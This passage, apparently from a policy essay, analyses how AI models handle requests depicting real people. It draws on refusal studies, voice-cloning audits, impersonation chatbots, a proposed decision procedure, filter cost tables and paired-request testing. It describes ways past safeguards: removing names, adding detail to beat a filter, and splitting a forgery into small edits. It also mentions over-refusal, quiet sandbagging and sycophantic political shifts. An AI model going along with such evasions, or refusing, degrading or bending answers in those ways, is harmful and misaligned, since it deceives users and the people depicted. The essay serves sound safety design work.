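- Half of the 56 prompts never named Craig, so many of the 30 failures may simply show that words describe a face badly.
- The three open-weight models never refused anything in the study. Among the commercial services alone, the refusal rate for Craig was seven in 44, or 16 percent.
- The judging model was right only 67.7 percent of the time on a separate test set. Always answering "no" would have been right 54 percent of the time on the same pictures.
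- The researchers offered the Craig pictures as an illustration, not as an estimate for actors in general.

In the broader results, models from Stability AI refused about 1 percent of all prompts, while Amazon's Titan refused about half. Two Amazon models and one from the video company Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity. If those three refused both kinds of prompt that named Craig, they account for six of the seven refusals of prompts naming him. Whether a user could get a picture of him therefore depended more on the choice of service than on anything in the request.

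Real people also got less protection than superheroes. On average, the models refused superhero and villain prompts most often and refused celebrity prompts less often than any other category except logos. In the illustrations, they refused Wonder Woman 15 times in 56 attempts, about twice as often as Craig. This may be because a film studio can bring a copyright claim over a character, while a person's claim over their face varies from state to state. It is still an odd order of priority, because a fictional character cannot be humiliated or lose an election.

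Encouragingly, adding up to 60 words of description to a prompt that named someone did not lower the refusal rate, although an earlier study had found that extra details could get prompts past the safety filter of the image model Stable Diffusion. Removing the name was still an effective way to avoid refusal. Across all subjects, the models refused only 7 to 8 percent of prompts without names, and 27 to 28 percent of those prompts produced a recognizable subject. The rate for real people was probably lower, because celebrities were by far the least likely subjects to be recognizable. But a filter that reads only the prompt will still miss some recognizable pictures of real people, which is a reason to check the finished picture too. Hoag and colleagues note that Google says it checks for celebrities at both stages.

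The study also cannot show which models made good decisions. A plain picture of Craig neither deceives nor insults anyone, and a fan might want one for a birthday card. A service that refuses every such prompt keeps famous faces out of pictures but also refuses harmless requests. None of the prompts asked for satire, a fake news photograph or an advertisement, and none involved a private person. A refusal rate for Craig's name alone cannot show whether a model makes these distinctions. A developer would have to test pairs of requests about the same person, such as Craig as a cartoon otter, which a good model would draw, and Craig in a realistic advertisement for a betting site, which it would decline.

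### Voices and role-play

Voice-cloning services have had particular trouble enforcing consent. In 2024 the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate asked six voice tools for clips of politicians making false statements about elections. The tools produced a convincing clip in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80 percent. ElevenLabs did better than most because it blocked the voices of leading American and British politicians, but it didn't block those of politicians elsewhere in Europe. This shows the limits of blocking a list of names, since an election in France needs the same protection as one in the United States.

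Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, examined six voice-cloning companies in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed. Users of their basic service could clone a voice by uploading a recording and ticking a box. The four included ElevenLabs, despite its rule on consent, and Lovo, which Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were suing. Some competitors asked the speaker to record a specific statement of consent, which is harder to fake with old recordings. Those checks protect the principal as well as the politician, because they work even if nobody has put the principal's name on a list.

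Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's apps had hosted flirtatious role-play chatbots named after Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other stars without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two that imitated Swift. The bots often insisted they were the real celebrities, and some produced photorealistic pictures of the stars in lingerie or in the bath. Meta said its rules prohibited direct impersonation but allowed labeled parody bots. Some of the bots had no label, and the company removed about a dozen bots shortly before the story appeared.

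Role-play can also involve people who wouldn't appear on any list of celebrities. In 2024 Drew Crecente discovered a chatbot on the role-play service Character.AI that used the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. A user had created it without asking him. The company removed the bot for breaking its rule against impersonation, but only after Crecente found it.

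## A decision procedure for a model

A model can protect people who aren't famous more reliably by applying the same few checks to every request that involves a real person than by relying on a list of celebrities. Such a list would not have stopped the chatbot that used Jennifer Crecente's name and photograph. The following procedure is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. *Does a flat exclusion apply?* The exclusions are sexual content about a real minor, realistic nude or sexual depictions of any identifiable person, and edits that undress or sexualize someone in a photograph. The model declines, whatever reason the user gives.
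2. *Would a stranger take the output as real, or as something the person approved?* If so, the model changes it until a stranger would not, or declines.
3. *Does it advertise something?* If so, the model needs good evidence of the person's permission.
4. *Does it replace a performance that people normally pay this person to give?* Again, the model needs evidence of permission.
5. *Is the person public or private?* Public figures have to put up with harsh comment on their public role. The model should not humiliate private people, invent damaging stories about them that readers might believe, or turn them into characters for strangers to chat with.
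6. *Otherwise, help.* The model makes what the user asked for, without demanding a reason or adding a warning.

Unless an exclusion applies, the model works through all the questions every time. A betting advertisement in an athlete's cloned voice, for example, raises several problems, and a label solves only one of them.

The exclusions come first because no later answer could change the result. Belief comes next because a convincing fake can harm people whatever its purpose, and because making a picture less realistic often also settles the question of replacement. Few people would buy an album by a cartoon version of a singer instead of the singer's own. The person's status comes late because most requests about private people are harmless, and a model that started with status might refuse to write a birthday poem for somebody's aunt.

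### Where the questions come from

| Question | Legal source | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Statutes such as the EU ban, since the court tests mostly miss this harm | Creativity, relevance and labels as excuses |
| Belief | The *Rogers* test | The requirement that the deception be explicit |
| Advertising | The relatedness test's rule on disguised advertisements | Its protection for nearly any work about the person |
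| Replacement | *Zacchini*, and the transformative use test's concern with lost sales | Credit for creative additions |
| Public or private | Defamation law, with humiliation added from ad hoc balancing | Open-ended weighing of each request |
| Otherwise, help | Narrow tailoring, from strict scrutiny | The need for a compelling government interest |

The predominant purpose test supplies nothing, because it depends on motives that a model cannot see.

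The questions about belief and replacement also follow a proposal by Preminger and Kugler. They would judge a deepfake by whether viewers would think it genuine or authorized and whether people normally get paid for such a use, instead of by how much the work adds. They compare two imaginary videos of the comedian Jerry Seinfeld. In one, a TikTok creator known for deepfakes puts him into a famous scene from *Pulp Fiction*. Viewers recognize the scene, nobody thinks Seinfeld agreed to it, and he would have charged little or nothing. In the other, a studio casts a digital Seinfeld in a new action film. The film's originality makes the problem worse, because audiences expect the actors in a studio's new film to have agreed to appear.

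The TikTok example is harder for a model than for a judge because the answer depends partly on where the user will post the clip, and the model doesn't have that information. Someone who has never seen *Pulp Fiction* might just see Seinfeld waving a gun. The model should therefore give more weight to clues inside the clip, such as an impossible event, than to jokes that only some viewers will get.

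Private people need more care on this question too. Preminger and Kugler point out that viewers know what a celebrity is like but cannot tell whether a stranger is acting out of character. Fans may doubt a video of an actor known for not drinking getting drunk at a wedding, but people who don't know a dentist would have no reason to doubt the same video of the dentist.

They admit that their approach has a drawback for teaching. A deepfake of Albert Einstein explaining physics would fool no one, but a realistic video of a president giving a civics lesson might fool some people, since presidents do visit schools. A court would have to allow or forbid the video, whereas a model can make a drawing of the president instead or write "simulation" on the blackboard behind him.

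The question about replacement should stay narrow. It covers an album in a cloned voice that competes with the singer's own records, but not a love song in a cloned voice that the user plays at home. It is the most debatable of the five questions because it protects income, which a court can restore later.

### Judging the output

The model should judge a request mainly by the effect the output would have if someone shared it outside the conversation. People who watch a posted clip do not see the prompt or the explanation that came with it, and the clip is the same whether a teacher or a swindler asked for it.

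Some evidence suggests that this approach works for text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved from training models to spot bad requests to training them to produce safe answers. Under the older method, the model o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused when the same question sounded slightly more suspicious. The new method scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness and multiplies the two scores, so an unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers a useful alternative can still score above zero.

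The researchers then trained two otherwise similar models, one with the old method and one with the new, and showed their answers to human reviewers. The reviewers judged 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the old model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the old model's more helpful in 30 percent. The study didn't involve pictures or voices, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a forger can also reword a request.

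Stated purpose should still count in three situations:

- **The user reveals a harmful purpose.** Yuan and colleagues say a model should refuse when someone clearly states an intent to do harm, even if it would otherwise give the information. A model that would draw a gentle cartoon of a classmate should stop if the user says it is meant to drive her out of school. People seldom invent bad motives for themselves, so this kind of statement is fairly reliable.
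- **The purpose changes the output.** A user who wants a fake news clip for a lesson on misinformation can use one with a label in the frame.
- **Little would go wrong if the user were lying.** The user's word is enough for a cousin's dancing video, but not for a recording of the cousin confessing to theft.

A model should seldom allow anything serious because of who a user claims to be. OpenAI explains why in a related Model Spec example, where a father of two asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate, using arguments tailored to him. The model should give general arguments instead, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. A user could just as easily pretend to be the actor they want the model to depict.

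### Between compliance and refusal

If the model flags a problem on one of the questions, it should usually change its output. It can do this in several ways, each of which leaves some problems unsolved.

| Response | Example | What it does not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Stylize | Draw the senator's resignation in ink | Humiliation; advertising |
| Label | Put "satire" inside the frame | Cropping; unpaid work; very damaging scenes |
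| Fictionalize | Give the dog poisoner a new name, job and street | Satire that needs its target |
| Decline one part | Write the surgeon's scene without the endorsement | Requests that are harmful throughout |
| Ask for evidence of permission | Ask to see a narrator's license before cloning her voice | Deception of other people |

Changing only the name is often not enough, as the *Bindrim* case showed. The model also has to change the facts that would let acquaintances identify the person.

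To decline only part of a request, the model has to separate what the user needs from what causes the harm. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model declines to target the neighbor and offers a persuasive letter for a general audience. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method with a similar aim. The method keeps a model's refusals but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

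The model should also tell the user what it has changed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) objects to a model quietly doing a worse job while implying that this is its best. If a user asks for a photorealistic image of a senator and gets a cartoon, one sentence of explanation lets the user accept the cartoon, suggest something else or go elsewhere.

Asking for evidence of permission prevents misuse, as blocking the request does, but it also tells users who have permission what to do next. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) tested how five AI systems handle such requests, using pictures of the researcher's own face. Ren told each system that a company's marketing team wanted to use a picture, attached a record of whether the person had agreed, and had the system allow the use, block it or ask for verification. When there was no record, or only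 a claim of spoken permission, OpenAI's system asked for verification in 23 of 24 runs. Google's, Alibaba's and Moonshot's each did so in only five to seven of 24, and blocked the use in the rest.

Ren also found that labels can mislead systems. When nobody had a license, some systems approved an advertisement with a recognizable portrait of Ren because they read that the picture was AI-generated and concluded that it showed no real person. A model should determine who is in a picture before considering how it was made.

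### What the errors cost

No filter is perfect, so a developer has to choose which mistakes to make more often. In an invented example, a model gets 1,000,000 requests to depict real people, of which 5,000 (0.5 percent) are abusive. A filter that catches 95 percent of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 4 percent of the rest would stop 4,750 abusive requests, miss 250 and refuse 39,800 legitimate ones.

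Although the filter sounds accurate, only about one in nine blocked requests is abusive, because legitimate requests outnumber abusive ones by 199 to 1. The filter refuses about 8.4 legitimate requests for every abusive one it stops, so it does more good than harm only if an average abusive request does more than 8.4 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal.

The ratio differs greatly between kinds of content. Suppose that one abusive sexual image does as much damage as 1,000 wrongful refusals, and one abusive cartoon as much as two. The next table compares this filter with a looser one, which catches 60 percent of abuse and wrongly blocks 0.2 percent of legitimate requests, and a stricter one, which catches 99 percent and wrongly blocks 10 percent. Total damage includes both the abuse that gets through and the wrongful refusals, with one wrongful refusal as the unit.

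| Filter | Abuse missed | Legitimate requests refused | Damage if all are sexual images | Damage if all are cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Looser | 2,000 | 1,990 | 2,001,990 | 5,990 |
| Original | 250 | 39,800 | 289,800 | 40,300 |
| Stricter | 50 | 99,500 | 149,500 | 99,600 |

The stricter filter is best for sexual images, and the looser one is best for cartoons. For cartoons, the original filter does about four times as much damage as having no filter. The case for strictness with sexual images is even stronger in practice, because abuse probably makes up far more than 0.5 percent of requests for realistic nudes of real people. If half of those requests were abusive, the original filter would stop 475,000 abusive requests and refuse only 20,000 legitimate ones.

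Askell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by imagining everyone who might send the same message. A model should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would use them to hurt others, and do other tasks even if most senders want to hurt someone, because they could do little harm with the result.

Intermediate responses further reduce the burden on users whom the filter wrongly flags. If three-quarters of these 39,800 users are satisfied with a label or a drawing, only 9,950 receive nothing useful.

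To replace the invented numbers, a developer needs to test both harmless and harmful requests. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image models, has 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. Unsafe prompts make up 28 percent of that set, which may not match real use, so a developer should measure the error rate for each type of prompt and apply both rates to the real mix of requests. A developer can also vary strictness by audience. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card says the company's filters applied stricter thresholds to videos that would appear in the app's social feed.

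### A cartoon that becomes a forgery

A user asks for a cartoon of a senator as a weathervane, spinning on top of a bridge that she voted both for and against. The model draws it because nobody would mistake it for a photograph, it doesn't sell anything, and her votes are a public matter. The user then asks for a less exaggerated face, and the model redraws it. If the user next asks for the picture to look like a photograph, the model can agree to that too, because the scene would still be obviously absurd.

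In the fourth message, the user asks the model to remove the weathervane and show her taking an envelope of cash from the bridge's builder. The edit is small, but it would produce a realistic picture of a bribe that never happened. A label would be a weak remedy for such a damaging scene. The model instead offers an ink drawing of the scene or a photorealistic image in which the envelope is as big as a mattress, and the user chooses the second.

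The fifth message asks for a ten-second video with a normal envelope and no label. The model declines, explains in a sentence that people would take the video for real footage, and offers to animate the ink drawing. The user replies that an article underneath will explain the joke. The model still declines because, even if that's true, people will share the video without the article.

A model should consider whether it would have made the final video if the user had requested it in the first message. If it compared each request only with the previous one, every edit would look minor. Askell and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of general policies partly because users may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Better editing tools make gradual drift easier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that can change a picture's style or setting while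 keeping more of its details, which also helps honest illustrators.

The model has no grounds to accuse this user of anything, because people often refine a picture without a plan. But if the user writes that the video has to fool people until the polls close, the model should stop making realistic pictures of the senator in this conversation, including the one with the mattress. It can still help the user write an accurate account of how the senator voted.

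### A role-play that ends in a message

Another user asks the model to play a living actor and chat about an imaginary film in which he runs a haunted bakery. The user is the only audience and knows the model is writing the replies, so the model plays along. When the user asks the "actor" about his divorce, the model can stay in character and change the subject, since an invented confession about a real marriage could hurt people if the user posted a screenshot.

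The user then says their sister adores the actor and turns 40 on Saturday, and asks for a written birthday greeting in his voice. The model writes one, and nothing so far has deceived anyone.

In the next message, the user asks the model to add the sister's name, take out the haunted bakery and format the greeting so that it looks like a direct message from the actor. The wording would hardly change, but the sister did not see the role-play begin and would think the actor had written to her. The model should decline to disguise the greeting and offer one that makes the impersonation clear, perhaps with the opening "Your brother made a computer pretend to be me." It could also suggest asking the actor's agent for a real greeting. Some actors sell them, so a convincing fake might also replace paid work.

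The harm would probably be small if the user meant to reveal the joke over cake. But the model has an easy alternative that keeps most of the fun, and it cannot tell this user from someone who sends the same words to a lonely fan. If the user then asks the "actor" to mention an investment or request money, the model should refuse outright and drop the character. It should refuse an audio version for the same reason.

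### The case for a simpler ban

A developer could replace all these questions with one rule, such as banning realistic depictions of real people without their verified consent. OpenAI's 2022 ban on pictures of public figures was even simpler, and applying it took no legal expertise.

Askell and colleagues, who generally prefer judgment to rules, say that clear rules make most sense when mistakes would do great harm, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. All three conditions arguably hold for realistic video and cloned voices, including the last, because a dishonest user could argue about every question in the procedure.

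Ren's results support this view. When Ren gave the five systems a rule that any use of a person's likeness needs valid permission, and varied only the record of that permission, they allowed none of 540 unauthorized uses. When Ren left out the rule and asked for an advertising brief, they wrote one without valid permission in 12 of 75 runs. OpenAI's system wrote nine of these, each with a caveat about the license. As Ren notes, a caveat doesn't stop anyone from using a finished advertisement. The experiment covered one person's face and no image generation, so it shows that models can follow a simple rule about written records but not that they can enforce consent in general.

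A consent rule can allow some uses of a person's likeness and forbid others. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, propose a registry that a model would check before each generation. Artists would be opted out by default and could opt in on their own terms. In their example, based on the musician Grimes's licensing scheme, a user may put her voice on an original song but not on Adele's "Rolling in the Deep". They acknowledge that the registry would need the industry's support and might favor artists who are already famous, and that people would try to get around it.

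For commercial uses of a voice or face, checking a registry of verified consent is better than relying on a user's word, and a developer should adopt one where it exists. If every depiction required registered consent, the senator could block the weathervane image by never registering. Limiting the requirement to realistic media would allow a drawing of the weathervane but still block a photorealistic version, which nobody would mistake for real. A developer whose model cannot reliably judge what strangers would believe should accept that loss and ban realistic video and voices without verified consent, while still allowing drawings and text.

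### The case for a more permissive rule

The opposite approach would keep the flat exclusions and a ban on fraud, and allow everything else. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests image filters on a set of policies that includes one of this kind. That policy allows a political cartoon that insults a public figure, but forbids deliberately using unlabeled AI or impersonation to steal another person's "reputation, assets, or trust".

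The best defense of a permissive approach is that the law already holds users responsible for what they publish. Refusals punish everyone for what a few might do. Joanne Jang's point that refusals have unseen downsides also supports this approach. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* adds that a company can start permissively and revise its policy as it learns from real use.

This argument is persuasive for text and drawings about public figures, nearly all of which the procedure already allows. It is less persuasive for convincing fakes of private people. A school principal cannot easily sue an anonymous account, and winning in court two years later will not undo the harm from the week when parents believed the recording. A ban on *deliberate* deception also has the same weakness as Google's rule, because a model can seldom tell whether a user intends to deceive.

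A developer who finds the procedure too strict should first drop the question about replacement. Without it, users could make more fan films and cloned songs, and performers would have to rely on the courts to recover lost income.

### Testing with paired requests

A developer can test whether a model follows the procedure by sending it pairs of requests that differ in one respect. Pairs that differ only in framing test resistance to manipulation. A request for a fake celebrity endorsement should get the same answer whether it is presented as an art project, as a class exercise or with no explanation. Other pairs should get different answers, such as requests for a cartoon and a realistic video of the same invented event. A model that refuses everything would pass the first kind of test but fail the second.

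Ren's experiment shows why it helps to change one fact at a time. Ren kept the face, the company and the request fixed, and separately varied the license and the note about the picture's origin. Without a license, the systems approved none of 30 requests when the note described a camera photograph, but 13 of 30 when it described an AI-generated portrait. An overall error rate would have hidden that pattern, since the systems made only 13 wrongful approvals in 689 runs.

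The developer should test political fairness with separate pairs of requests. It could request the same unflattering cartoon of two politicians from rival parties who hold similar offices, are about equally famous, and are being mocked for the same kind of controversy. Good matches are hard to find among real politicians, so some pairs should use invented candidates who differ only in party.

A model can agree to both requests and still treat them differently, so counting refusals is not enough. *Clash of Languages* (2026) scores pairs of political answers for refusal and for hedging, and subtracts one side's score from the other's. For cartoons, reviewers who do not know the purpose of the test could also rate how harsh each drawing is and record whether the model added a label. To compare more than two parties, the developer could follow *Polistemics* (2026), which reports the gap between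 the best-treated and worst-treated party. In its tests of political information about German and Dutch parties, the average gap ranged from 4.7 percentage points for a GPT model to 11.9 for a Qwen model.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) shows that refusal rates alone can be misleading. On its paired political prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused at similar rates, 8 and 10 percent, but Gemini scored 91 percent for even-handedness and Grok only 53 percent.

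A user's apparent politics can also distort a test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models moved their answers to the right when told the person asking was a conservative Republican. This shift was about 13 times as large as the shift from the matching left-wing cue, apparently because the models already treated the person asking as a Democrat. A developer should therefore keep the description of the user the same within each pair, then repeat the whole set with a different description.

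Small tests will miss moderate bias. If a model refuses 10 percent of cartoons about one party and 15 percent about the other, then by a standard calculation the developer needs nearly 700 requests per party to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The developer should rerun the test after every update, because a change that makes the model better at spotting forgeries may also make it refuse more cartoons about whichever party appears in more forgeries.
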